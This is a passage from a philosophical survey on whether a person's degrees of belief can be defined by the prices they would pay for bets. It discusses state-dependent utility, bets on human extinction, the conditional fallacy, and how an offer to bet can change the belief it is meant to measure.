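Other reactions can be detected from his choices. Suppose that Mr Smith would become cautious after his wife's death, so that the utility of a sum x would be √x instead of x. He can bet on failure, to which he gives a probability of 0.5, or on success combined with a one-in-five draw, to which he gives 0.1. For a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the combination, with an expected utility of 10 against 5. For a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on failure, with 1.5 against 0.9. His choice with the larger prize suggests that he thinks failure is less likely than the combination, and his choice with the smaller prize suggests the opposite. This pattern violates Savage's postulates, so the theorist would notice that something was wrong. The theorist would also notice if Mr Smith would turn ascetic and prefer less money to more, because he would then rather bet on an impossible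 event than on failure.

Savage's answer to such cases was to redescribe the prizes. For Mr Smith, "$50 and the operation has failed" becomes a different prize from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". But Savage's method needs acts that yield the same prize in every state, so Mr Smith would have to form a preference about receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. Baccelli objects to these impossible acts, and also to ruling out state-dependent value by definition instead of finding out whether it is present. Tsakas reports that Savage himself told Aumann the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

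### Preferences that go beyond choices

Some decision theorists accept that probability and utility can't be separated, and work with their product. The product is enough to predict what Mr Smith will choose, but it doesn't answer Mrs Smith's question. Others, following Drèze, study people who can influence the event, such as an archer who may deliberately miss a target. How people use their influence can reveal things about their beliefs that bets on events they can't influence do not. But Mr Smith can't affect the operation, and most people with an opinion about extinction can't noticeably affect whether it happens.

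Baccelli favours Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's approach, which uses hypothetical preferences. Besides making ordinary bets, Mr Smith compares lotteries whose outcomes specify both a sum of money and the result of the operation. The lotteries' probabilities are stated, so his own beliefs about how the operation will go don't affect the comparison.

Suppose he says he is indifferent between "a million dollars and my wife has died" and a lottery with a 1% chance of the best outcome, "a million dollars and she has survived", and a 99% chance of the worst, "no money and she has died". He is also indifferent between "no money and she has survived" and a lottery with a 98% chance of the best outcome and a 2% chance of the worst. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, a million dollars adds 0.01 if she dies and 0.02 if she survives, so k is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. His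 ordinary bets show that he values a million dollars conditional on failure half as much as a million conditional on success. Since k accounts for the whole difference, he must consider failure and success equally likely.

The method assumes that Mr Smith's hypothetical preferences match the preferences behind his actual bets. It also assumes that the comparisons are meaningful, which is less obvious. Nobody can choose between being certainly widowed with a million dollars and having a 1% chance of not being widowed. A person chooses while holding one set of beliefs about the operation, but these comparisons involve several incompatible sets. Baccelli concludes that they don't correspond to choices, "neither as ordinary ones, nor as counterfactual ones". Someone with power over life and death could perhaps offer Mr Smith such a choice, but he would then be deciding his wife's fate instead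 of betting on it.

Baccelli claims that any complete solution must use preferences of this kind when the person has no influence over the event. The argument is very strong for the downhearted and devastated husbands. Rival representations fit all their ordinary choices, so we need something other than a choice to decide between them. Even the assumption that money has the same value in every state is a claim about hypothetical preferences. The choices of the cautious and ascetic husbands do show that something is wrong. For them, Baccelli relies on the fact that no known method covers every combination of such reactions, and conjectures that none can.

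Defenders of the hypothetical-bet analysis already appeal to choices that nobody makes, so they might not mind another hypothesis. But they appeal to what Anna would choose if someone made her an offer, and Baccelli argues that such counterfactual choices are not enough. He cites a proof by Karni and Philippe Mongin that comparisons made under a single supposed set of beliefs leave a person's actual beliefs undetermined.

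Even hypothetical preferences are of limited use for the devastated husband. They show that k is 0, so the theorist knows not to read his price of 0 as certainty of success. But any probability multiplied by 0 is 0, so the theorist can't infer his credence from his bets. Likewise, if no prize would matter to Anna after extinction, the method can't distinguish a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.9.

### Other ways to separate belief from value

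In 2019 Baccelli argued that choices can sometimes identify a person's beliefs about an event even if the person can't influence it, provided that the person doesn't maximise expected utility. Many economists had thought that such influence was necessary.

Anna's own case shows why. To construct a rival account of her credences of 0.1 and 0.9, a theorist multiplies the first by x and the second by y, and adjusts the value of money to compensate. The new numbers must add up to 1, so 0.1x + 0.9y = 1. This equation has infinitely many solutions. Now consider Ben, whose credence in extinction is spread over the range from 0.05 to 0.2, and who values each bet by whichever credence in that range makes it look worst. He uses 0.05 when he buys a ticket on extinction and 0.2 when he sells one. If the value of money depends on the state but not on which bet he makes, the same x and y must work for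 both:

> 0.05x + 0.95y = 1 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 1.

The only solution is x = y = 1, so there is no rival account. In general, Baccelli's result requires at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It also requires that no state is null, which excludes extinction if prizes would be worthless afterwards. The result does not cover people who maximise expected utility, whose beliefs still cannot be identified from their choices. Baccelli also grants that the range of probabilities in a model like Ben's may reflect caution as well as belief.

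Tsakas proposes betting on a different event. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50% chance of receiving a promising drug in a clinical trial and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which he received. She makes two bets on whether he had the placebo, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he doesn't. Tsakas assumes that once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Money is therefore worth the same to her whichever side of a bet wins, so k cancels and her betting rates are her conditional credences.

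Suppose these rates are 0.2 if he recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't. If r is her overall credence in his recovery, the two rates must average out to the known 50% chance of a placebo:

> 0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25.

By the rule for conditional probability, her credence that he will recover if he had the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.1. Since a placebo makes no difference, 0.1 was also her credence before anyone mentioned the trial. If there is no trial, a doctor's prediction can replace it, provided the wife knows there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan. Both methods require her to accept the stated 50%, update her beliefs by the rules of probability, and regard the drug or the doctor's prediction as relevant to his recovery.

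The method works for any k above 0 and needs no impossible choices. But Anna would have to make a bet that counts only if humanity is extinct, for example on whether a forecaster who predicted extinction was a charlatan. If money is worthless to her in that case, she has no reason to prefer one answer to another. The bet that counts only if humanity survives would still work, but it gives only one equation with two unknowns: her credence in extinction if the forecaster is a charlatan and if the forecaster is an expert.

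*A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* instead has an analyst use a client's bets on one event to find the sum whose utility is halfway between those of two others, and assume that bets on another event would yield the same midpoint. The analyst can check this assumption. Mr Smith would fail the check if he became cautious, because the midpoint between 0 and 100 is 50 when utility equals the sum of money, but 25 when it equals the square root of the sum. But he would pass if he became downhearted, because halving the value of every sum doesn't change the midpoints. The check therefore can't detect a k that is the same for all sums, which is the kind that produced the misleading prices in Anna's table.

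### Supposing that money keeps its value after extinction

A defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis can stipulate, as part of the circumstances K, that k is 1. The formula then gives c = p, so Anna's price equals her credence. This kind of repair is harmless in Forgery. We suppose that the notes are genuine however the coin landed, and since their being genuine doesn't affect the coin, you have no reason to change your credence in heads.

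Extinction is different, because money is valuable mainly for what other people will provide in return. If an honest payer gave Anna 100 after everyone else had died, she could not use it. For k to be 1, K must include a living Anna and something she would enjoy as much as she would enjoy 100 now. She may consider this particular sort of extinction less likely than the sort she fears.

The defender could instead change Anna's preferences and suppose that she would care about the prize regardless of what it could buy. But then the bettor's values differ from Anna's, and values can influence beliefs. People who dread an outcome sometimes convince themselves it won't happen, and someone who could enjoy a prize after extinction might dread extinction less.

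Treating k = 1 as a convention for converting prices into probabilities is no better. Anyone may adopt that convention, just as anyone may quote the election bet in dollars instead of euros, but the resulting number need not be Anna's credence.

If k = 1 is a claim about the imagined circumstances, it can be false, and the measured credence would then be wrong too. Suppose that even in those circumstances, extra money would be worth half as much to Anna after extinction. Her credence of 0.1 would then look like 0.05. Further bets on extinction in those circumstances couldn't reveal the mistake, because someone with a lower credence and a k of 1 would make the same choices. The defender would have to ask Anna how much a gain of 100 would matter to her after extinction, compared with the same gain if humanity survived, and rely on her answer even though none of her choices could confirm it.

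## The conditional fallacy

If we suppose that someone could pay Anna after human extinction, we may change the belief that her price is meant to reveal. Analyses of colour, truth, knowledge and reasons for action face the same kind of problem. Robert Shope's 1978 article *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* drew attention to it, and philosophers still call it the conditional fallacy.

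The analyses at risk have the form

> P if and only if, were C the case, M would be the case.

P is the fact under analysis, such as a thing's colour or a person's credence. C describes a test, and M is the result that should indicate P. The conditional fallacy is to overlook that carrying out the test would change P, or would produce or prevent M for reasons unconnected with P. The analysis can then be wrong about cases where nobody carries out the test. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) quotes a broad definition from the philosopher Robert Johnson, on which the mistake is to overlook "dependencies between the analysandum and the antecedent and consequent" (P, C and M respectively).

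On one analysis of colour, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Suikkanen retells Mark Johnston's counterexample of a shy chameleon in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*. The chameleon is green when alone but turns red whenever anyone looks at it. Because it would look red if people looked, the analysis implies that it is red even when it is unobserved and green.

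The error can also occur when P is true and the counterfactual is false. Suppose a person has a reason to do something if and only if they would want to do it if they were fully informed and fully rational. Robertson (2003) points out in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* that people often have a reason to look something up. But a fully informed person would have nothing to look up and wouldn't want to, so the analysis implies that nobody ever has such a reason.

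On a similar analysis of rational belief, you ought to believe whatever you would believe if you were ideally rational and well informed. You would then correctly believe "I am ideally rational", but it doesn't follow that you ought to believe it now.

One example from the theory of knowledge is especially close to the case of credence, because P is itself a fact about what someone believes. According to a simple defeasibility theory, a justified belief is not knowledge if there is some truth such that the person would lose their justification for the belief if they were justified in believing that truth. Suppose the number of stars in our galaxy is even, and Anna has no opinion on the matter. She seems to know that she doesn't believe the number is even. But if she were justified in believing it was even, she would presumably believe it, and would no longer be justified in thinking that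 she didn't. The theory therefore implies that she doesn't know this quite obvious fact about her own mind.

### Truth as what ideal inquirers would believe

Some philosophers hold that the truth can't lie beyond all possible evidence, and analyse it as what ideal inquirers would believe. The view goes by the name of the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, although Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, is unsure that Peirce ever held it in this form. Let Q be the sentence "conditions are ideal for inquiry". The analysis is then:

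> P is true if and only if, were Q true, inquirers would believe P.

Alvin Plantinga derived a strange consequence from this in 1982. Wright's generalised version puts Q itself in place of P. Suppose conditions could be ideal without inquirers believing that they were. In that situation Q is true, so by the analysis inquirers would believe Q if Q were true. Since Q is true there, they do believe it, which contradicts the supposition. So conditions cannot be ideal without inquirers believing that they are. Therefore, even in our actual situation, inquirers would believe Q if Q were true. By the analysis, Q is then true, and conditions for inquiry are already ideal.

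Nobody who defines truth as what would be believed under ideal conditions thinks that conditions are already ideal. Plantinga argued that the definition makes them ideal in every possible world, since an analysis of truth should hold necessarily. Ideal conditions include a suitably placed inquirer, so every possible world would have to contain one, but human beings might never have existed. He concluded that the only sensible way to hold such a theory is to believe in God. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, think he misreads the result, which they attribute to the form of the analysis and not to anything about God.

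Wright gives a shorter counterexample, in which P is "conditions will never be ideal". This is very probably true. According to the analysis, it is true if and only if inquirers in ideal conditions would believe it, but they would have to be very confused to do so.

Hilary Putnam, whom many readers took to hold the Peircean view, said he had never had in mind one set of conditions that was ideal for every question. To find out whether there is a chair in his study, for example, he needs to be in the study with the light on, good eyesight and a clear head. But as Wright replies, those conditions also seem ideal for finding out whether Putnam is in his study with the light on, good eyesight and a clear head, so Plantinga's argument can be repeated for that question.

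Brogaard and Salerno offer a case that they think no choice of conditions can avoid. Let P be "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true". If conditions are ideal for determining whether P is true, then they are ideal for at least one statement, P itself, so P is true. From this, an argument like Plantinga's shows that P is true in every possible world. Every possible world would then contain someone able to inquire, which amounts to a form of idealism. However, *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* contends that arguments of this type are valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions. The shorter counterexample requires much less logic and most closely resembles a bet on extinction.

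### When an analysis is at risk

Wright concludes more generally that a claim P can't be equivalent, purely as a matter of concepts, to a counterfactual about an indicator of P unless testing for P is guaranteed not to change whether P is true. Suppose Anna's credence in rain is 0.3, but an offer to bet would raise it to 0.5. If her bets would match her credence at the time, the analysis wrongly puts her current credence at 0.5. It gives the correct figure only if she would bet at 0.3, and those bets would misstate the credence she had while betting.

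Brogaard and Salerno locate the danger in cases where C is not logically independent of P. That covers their examples about truth, but the chameleon shows that a causal connection is enough. Most tests change something, so we also have to ask what the test changes. *The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa 2006) begins with Gilbert Ryle's examples of a soluble sugar lump and a sleeper who knows French. On Ryle's view, saying that the sleeper knows French means that he would respond sensibly if, for example, someone addressed him in French. Addressing him would presumably wake him up, but it wouldn't change whether he knows French.

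Many philosophers have concluded from the counterexamples that dispositions, at least, have no conditional analysis. Michael Fara wrote in 2005 that conditionals were unsuited to the task. Dever and colleagues reject this conclusion, and it does seem too hasty, because a counterexample refutes only the particular formula it is aimed at. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, but he left open whether adding a further condition could fix the definition. To rule out conditional analyses altogether, a sceptic would have to show that every way of describing the test leaves some interference in place. This leaves a conditional analysis possible, but someone who defines credence by hypothetical bets still has to produce a version that works.

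Fara's alternative may not avoid conditionals. He analysed dispositions using habitual sentences such as "it breaks when struck", which can be true despite exceptions. Yli-Vakkuri (2010) argues in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions* that this analysis is equivalent to a conditional one with the proviso "other things being equal", and that it has no evident advantage over a simpler conditional analysis that C. B. Martin had already considered.

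### Adding provisos

We can add a condition to the antecedent that the test doesn't interfere with what it measures. For example, we could say that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers provided its surface stayed as it is now. Under this definition the chameleon is green, as it should be. David Lewis repaired the analysis of dispositions in a similar way, by requiring that the property responsible for the disposition persist during the test.

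The proviso that the chameleon's skin stays in the same state is acceptable because a biologist can describe that state without using any words for colours. The corresponding proviso for Anna is that her credence stays the same when someone offers her the bet, and this makes the definition of credence circular. Saying "other things being equal" doesn't help, since her credence is one of the things that must stay equal. A defender could try to specify the state of Anna's brain instead, but nobody knows which features of it to hold fixed.

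Some provisos also contradict the condition being tested. One example involves the claim that conditions for inquiry will never be ideal. With the proviso added, the analysis asks what inquirers would believe if conditions were ideal and the claim were still true. No possible world fits that description, so on Lewis's account of counterfactuals the amended analysis would count the claim as true whatever the facts were.

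Wright prefers to move P inside the conditional:

> Were C the case, P would be true if and only if M were the case.

He explains the difference with the example of an omniscient being. Believers and atheists can agree that such a being would believe all truths and nothing else. Suppose we express this by saying that P is true if and only if, were there an omniscient being, it would believe P. If P is "there is an omniscient being", then such a being would believe P, so P is true. We have then proved that the being exists from what omniscience means. The correct claim is that an omniscient being would believe whatever would be true if it existed. This claim has the same form as Wright's formula and doesn't imply anything about whether the being exists.

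Wright accepts that the formula is no longer an analysis. Like Carnap's rule for "soluble", which Wright names as the prototype, it leaves open whether P is true when C is not the case. Wright can accept this because he only wants a constraint on truth that rules out a perfect theory being false, but someone who wants to define credence can't. The corresponding claim about Anna is that if someone offered her a bet in circumstances K, her credence would be x if and only if her betting rate were x. That may well be true, but it concerns the credence she would have after the offer. To infer her present credence, we also need the premise that the offer would leave it unchanged, and we can't state that premise without already having the concept of credence.

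Wright's formula also needs an independent description of C. If C is just whatever it would take for inquirers to get P right, the formula constrains nothing, and even his opponents can accept it.

### Asking an ideal adviser

Gary Watson described a squash player so bad-tempered that when she loses, she can't shake her opponent's hand without hitting her. Southwood calls her Alma in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*. On the view that Alma ought to do whatever she would want to do if she were fully informed and rational, she ought to shake hands after losing, because a calm and rational Alma would want to and could do it safely. But the actual Alma ought to go and cool down.

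Michael Smith repairs the account by asking what the ideal Alma would want the actual Alma to do. The ideal Alma knows about the actual Alma's temper, so she would want her to stay away from the net. This separates the person who judges from the person in the situation, so idealising the first doesn't alter the second. It also accounts for reasons to look things up, because a fully informed adviser can recommend a visit to the library to someone who isn't. Robertson also discusses David Sobel's example of a food with a unique taste that is worth trying once and never again. An adviser who has already tried it has no reason to eat it, but she can recommend it to someone who hasn't.

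The repair requires a counterpart who can want something on someone else's behalf. Suikkanen notes that it can't help with colour, because there are no fully rational chameleons to advise the actual ones. The repair may fail even where there are suitable advisers. Southwood proposed that an act is wrong if it violates the code we would agree to live by if we were perfectly rational in our deliberations with one another. Such people might well agree to settle every dispute by long discussions in which everyone takes part. Actual people often have too little time for this, and would often do harm by trying. The repair would have the ideal people agree on how we should live, but they can only make agreements about how they themselves will live.

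To avoid this problem, the ideal people could instead agree on how they would live in our circumstances. According to Suikkanen, Southwood himself found a problem with that version. A code for our world has to take into account that most affluent people give very little to charity. It might require very little of each donor because others give so little, or a great deal because so much need remains. Either amount would be wrong for the ideal people, since everyone in their world gives and a moderate contribution from each is enough. The revised theory also applies our code to them, so it gives the wrong answer about them instead of about us. Southwood still finds the adviser model appealing, but grants that it faces "formidable challenges".

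The conditional fallacy also returns if the adviser has to talk to the person. Kate Manne proposed that someone has a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with an ideal adviser would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun imagines Ms. Introvert, who is lonely after a long time without seeing anyone but finds every conversation exhausting. She has an excellent reason to call an old friend. But after talking to the adviser, she would have had all the company she could stand and wouldn't want to call anyone.

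Manne's general reply to such worries is to keep the conversation short. This works for a man who is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. If the adviser told him what was in the glass, he would no longer want to find out, but if she told him only that it wasn't gin, he would want to know what it was. The reply doesn't help Ms. Introvert, because Hyun can stipulate that even the briefest exchange exhausts her. An offer to bet resembles Manne's conversation more than Smith's silent adviser, because Anna can't respond to an offer without being aware of it.

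The silent adviser doesn't help much with extinction bets either. Suppose we ask what an ideal Anna would want the actual Anna to pay for an extinction ticket. The ideal Anna knows that the actual Anna could never collect, so she would want her to pay nothing. If we tell the ideal Anna to assume that the actual Anna could collect, we reintroduce the supposition we wanted to avoid. A fully informed adviser would also know whether humanity was going to die out, and her advice would depend on that and not on what Anna believes. Robertson suggests that an adviser may need only the relevant information, but here the adviser would have to share Anna's uncertainty exactly, and we couldn't specify that without mentioning Anna's credence.

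### Offering, accepting and paying

In the hypothetical-bet analysis, P is Anna's credence, C is an offer made in circumstances K, and M is her willingness to trade at certain prices. A change in the world does not by itself make the analysis fail. If K makes rain more likely but Anna doesn't know this, her credence in rain and her betting rate can stay the same.

Receiving the offer may change her credence before she names a price, for instance if she suspects that the person making it knows something she doesn't.

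The antecedent in the analysis doesn't include accepting the bet, but Anna has to consider what would happen if she accepted. Suppose the bet is on whether she will go running tomorrow. Owning a ticket that pays 100 if she runs would give her a reason to run, so she might pay far more for it than her present credence would suggest, even without any change in that credence. Bets on extinction largely avoid this problem, because Anna can do almost nothing to cause or prevent extinction.

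Payment is more troublesome. A payer affects Anna's price only if she expects to receive the money, so K has to include a belief that she doesn't now have. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that by 2040 nobody anywhere will be able to settle a bet. If K includes someone who will be able to settle bets in 2040, and Anna is sure of this, she will pay nothing for a ticket on that proposition, so the analysis gives her a credence of 0. This is the same mistake as asking inquirers in ideal conditions whether conditions will ever be ideal. We can't fix it by requiring her credence to stay at 0.1, because she would then have to doubt that anyone could pay her while being certain that someone could.

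"Humans will be extinct by 2040" is a different proposition, and K doesn't rule it out, because the payer need not be human. But if Anna mostly fears an extinction that would leave nobody at all, human or not, her price in K will be well below 0.1.

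## How an offer to bet changes the belief being tested

Frank Ramsey noticed in 1926 that proposing a bet to someone can change the opinion it is supposed to measure. In a passage that Rabinowicz and Eriksson quote, he compared this to a difficulty in physics. One way to measure an electric field is to put a charge in it and record the force on the charge. But the new charge also exerts a force on the charges that produce the field, and if these move, the field changes.

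A physicist can reduce the disturbance by using a smaller charge, but reducing the stake of a bet helps less. A ticket worth a penny gives Anna little reason to influence the outcome, but a stranger who offers her one may still know something she doesn't.

Many objections to the betting interpretation concern people whose bets don't show what they believe, such as someone who thinks gambling is a sin. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) argue in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that even a willing bettor's choices depend on a different belief from the one under study. Someone considering a bet on a proposition A needs to judge how likely A would be if they made the bet, given that they had the opportunity to make it, and this can differ from how likely they now think A is. Interference is any effect that a bet, or the opportunity to bet, has on the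 proposition or on the bettor's belief in it.

### Bets that affect their own outcome

Anna is fairly confident that she will fall asleep tonight. If she bet on it, though, she might lie awake for hours trying to win, because trying to fall asleep makes it harder. She therefore has good reason to pay less for the bet than her present confidence would suggest.

A bet can also affect its outcome when the bettor doesn't try to win it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson consider a bet that you will be happy next week. You might spend the week worrying about losing or regretting the bet, or you might look forward to the money and be happier for it. The bet can therefore raise or lower the chance that you will be happy, and an observer who knows only your price for the bet can't tell which effect you expected.

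Staying awake is different from falling asleep because Anna can do it deliberately, at least for a while. She may be nearly certain that she will sleep tonight and still pay a high price for a ticket that pays out if she doesn't sleep, because she could drink coffee and collect the money.

### Offers that carry information

If someone at a racecourse offers to sell Anna a ticket on a horse, she may wonder whether the seller has heard that the horse is lame. She may have the same worry if she proposes the bet herself and the other person accepts at once.

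Hiding the direction of the bet doesn't always help. Gillies's psychologist hid it to remove her subject's reasons for naming a high or low price. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe a bookmaker who also makes Anna agree to bet before telling her which side she will take. The offer gives her no evidence for or against the proposition, so her credence stays the same. But she may suspect that he knows the answer and will give her the losing side.

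Suppose her credence that a certain candidate will win is 0.5, and the bookmaker names a price of 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if the candidate wins. If he knows the result, he will sell her the ticket when the candidate is going to lose and buy it from her when the candidate is going to win, so she loses 50 either way. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that he knows, and that otherwise he will choose a side at random, her expected loss is 10. It would be 10 at any other price too, so she should refuse every price, although her credence is still 0.5.

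The terms of a bet can arouse suspicion too. If a stranger offered Anna a bet that would win her a pound if Paris is in France and lose her her house if it isn't, she would be wise to refuse. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that people are never fully certain even of what they know. *Extreme Betting* (González de Prado Salas 2019) argues instead that the offer changes the bettor's evidence, because someone who proposes such needlessly harmful losses no longer seems trustworthy enough to bet with. Anna could therefore have been certain about Paris until the stranger made the offer.

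A defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis can specify in the circumstances K that the bookmaker has no inside knowledge. Rabinowicz notes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that theorists who identify credences with betting rates already idealise in this way, and that they could also suppose that a random mechanism generates the offers. This works reasonably well for most propositions, but it can't work for all of them. For example, Anna's credence that nobody and nothing will offer her a bet today may be 0.99, but it drops to 0 once she receives an offer, whatever its source.

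### The rule for accepting a bet

Rabinowicz and Eriksson express both kinds of interference in one rule. A bet b on A is acceptable to a person if and only if its price divided by its stake does not exceed

> P(if b were made, A would be true | there is an opportunity to bet on A).

P stands for the person's credences now, before any offer, and the vertical bar means "given that". The rule thus concerns how confident the person is, supposing they can bet on A, that A would be true if they did.

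If making the bet would have no causal effect on A, as far as the person can tell, the expression reduces to P(A | there is an opportunity to bet on A). If the opportunity is also not evidence for or against A, the expression reduces further to P(A). The betting rate is sure to match the person's credence only when both conditions hold. If neither holds, the rate could still match if the causal and evidential effects cancel out.

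Here is a case in which neither condition holds. Anna's credence that she will be asleep by midnight is 0.9. Ben made the coffee after dinner, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that he used ordinary coffee instead of decaffeinated. Her chance of being asleep by midnight is 0.45 after ordinary coffee and 0.95 after decaffeinated, so her overall credence is

> 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.9.

Ben now offers to sell her a ticket that pays 100 if she is asleep by midnight. She thinks he would make such an offer with a probability of 0.9 if he had used ordinary coffee, and 0.1 if he hadn't. Her credence that the coffee was ordinary therefore rises from 0.1 to

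> (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5,

and her credence that she will be asleep by midnight falls to 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.7. She also expects that having money on it would keep her awake, taking another 0.2 off her chances whichever coffee she drank. The figure that matters for her decision is therefore 0.5, and she should pay at most 50 for the ticket. If the bet couldn't affect her sleep, she should pay up to 70. Only if Ben's offer also told her nothing about the coffee should she pay up to 90, as her original credence would suggest.

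### Whether only the later belief matters

Part of this discrepancy may seem harmless. Anna's credence falls to 0.7 when Ben makes his offer, so if the bet couldn't affect her sleep, her highest price would match the credence she had when she named it. Bradley and Leitgeb accept that credence and price still match when an offer changes the credence, so they needed the case of the forged banknotes to separate the two. Rabinowicz and Eriksson read them as holding that the credence relevant to behaviour is the one you have after the offer.

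That position is sensible for Bradley and Leitgeb, who don't define credence by bets, but it is an inadequate defence of the betting interpretation. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the interpretation should also cover the credences people have before an offer, and that these are the ones an investigator is trying to elicit. Anna had a credence of 0.9 before Ben spoke, and no price she names afterwards reveals it.

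The answer is even stronger against hypothetical bets. If nobody ever makes the offer, Anna never forms the later belief, so the analysis could only be about her earlier one. A defender might say that she is already disposed to pay 90 and that the offer would remove this disposition, but then her credence is no longer defined by the price she would actually pay.

The reply also doesn't solve the problem of causal interference. Even after the offer, if Anna thinks she may refuse the ticket, her credence that she will be asleep by midnight should be above 0.5, but she should pay at most 50 for the ticket.

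### What accepting a bet reveals about the bettor

Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.9 that she isn't a gambler. Someone offers to sell her, for 75, a ticket that pays 100 if she isn't one. Buying it would be some evidence that she is a gambler, and her credence that she isn't, given that she buys, is only 0.6. The ticket's expected payout is therefore 90 by her current credence but 60 given that she buys it, so whether she should buy it depends on which credence she should use.

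Decision theorists disagree about whether she should buy the bet. On evidential decision theory, she should evaluate an act by her credences conditional on performing it. Buying then has an expected gain of 60 − 75 = −15, so she should refuse. On causal decision theory, she should consider only what her act would cause. A single bet won't make her a gambler, so she should use her credence of 0.9. Her expected gain is then 90 − 75 = 15, and she should buy. The same disagreement arises if she offers someone else a bet on whether she is fond of risk, since making the offer would be evidence that she is.

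Rabinowicz and Eriksson's rule agrees with causal decision theory, because it depends on what would be true if the person made the bet. On that theory, the gambler case is not a counterexample to the betting interpretation. But what the opportunity to bet reveals, and any effects of betting, still matter, so the coffee and sleep cases remain counterexamples.

The same dispute affects the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first awakening. Each time, they offer her a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Suppose, controversially, that her credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes. Her present choice can't affect her choice at any other awakening, so on causal decision theory she should pay up to 1/2. But if she buys now, she has reason to think she will buy at every awakening. On evidential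 decision theory, buying at a price of c therefore means gaining 1 − c after heads and losing 2c after tails, so she breaks even at c = 1/3. To infer her credence from the most she would pay, someone would have to know which theory she follows.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that causal decision theory doesn't completely remove the problem. While Anna considers the ticket, she may notice that she is inclined to buy it. This is evidence that she is a gambler, so her credence that she isn't one may drop below 0.75 before she decides, making the ticket a bad buy. If she then leans towards refusing, her credence may rise again. Rabinowicz describes a similar instability in the Death in Damascus problem, where leaning towards either option gives a person evidence that the other would be better.

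### Betting on what one is about to do

An offer to bet interferes most with a belief when the belief is about an act that the bettor is deciding whether to perform. Some philosophers think that people have no credences about such acts. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a model of a decision should not assign probabilities to the options, partly because the model would have no use for them. People choose according to what they think would result from each option and how much they would like that result, and the probability that they will choose an option makes no difference.

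Spohn's other reason concerns bets. If Anna had a credence that she would go running this morning, she should be willing to bet on it at the corresponding rate. But whether she takes such a bet depends on how much she would gain, not on the rate. Suppose she would go running only if she gained more than 4 by it. If she is offered a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she runs, she can gain 5, so she buys it and runs. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, she can gain only 2, so she doesn't buy it and stays in. She accepts the first bet and refuses the second, although the rate is 2/3 for both.

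Spohn knows that people talk about how likely they are to do things. He might say that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be the best choice, such as a heatwave or an offer of a thousand marks to wear them. He thinks the remark is out of place once he has to decide what to put on.

Isaac Levi argues for much the same conclusion from a different result about bets. Suppose Anna prefers running to staying in, and she can buy a ticket that pays 100 if she runs. She can decide about the ticket and the run together. At any price below 100, buying the ticket and running is better than running without it, and at 100 she breaks even. Her betting rate for running is therefore 1. If this is her credence, she is certain that she will run. But in Levi's view, people cannot choose an option they are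 certain they won't take, so staying in is no longer an option for her. Only rational options would then be left, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do either on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be keen to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but accelerating is a bad idea if there is any doubt about the swerve. Similarly, if Anna has any doubt that she will run after buying the ticket, she shouldn't pay 100 for it.

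In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replies that Anna is choosing between combinations and controls the whole combination. If she isn't choosing whether to run, she can doubt whether she will, but then she isn't deliberating. Levi adds that his conclusion is more limited than his critics suppose. He doesn't think it incoherent to assign probabilities to one's own options, but he thinks these probabilities can't double as fair betting rates, and that without this role they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

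Levi is right about the combined choice, but then we can infer from the betting rate of 1 only that Anna prefers to run, not how likely she thinks she is to run. Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating person has no betting rates that could serve as credences in their options, and concludes that we should stop identifying credences with betting rates.

Ramsey's own theory doesn't allow credences about a choice one is now making either. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that in his model, a bet on such a choice only adds a reward to one of the options. In 1929 Ramsey wrote that whether one will perform an act one is considering is "not an intellectual problem", although one can treat one's future acts as such a problem by "dissociating one's future self". Liu and Price regard much of the dispute as terminological. Anyone can add probabilities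 for present acts to the model, for instance from a phone that predicts what its owner will do, but must then decide whether to call them the owner's credences. Defining credence as a betting rate already settles that question, so the definition needs support from what people can believe while deliberating.

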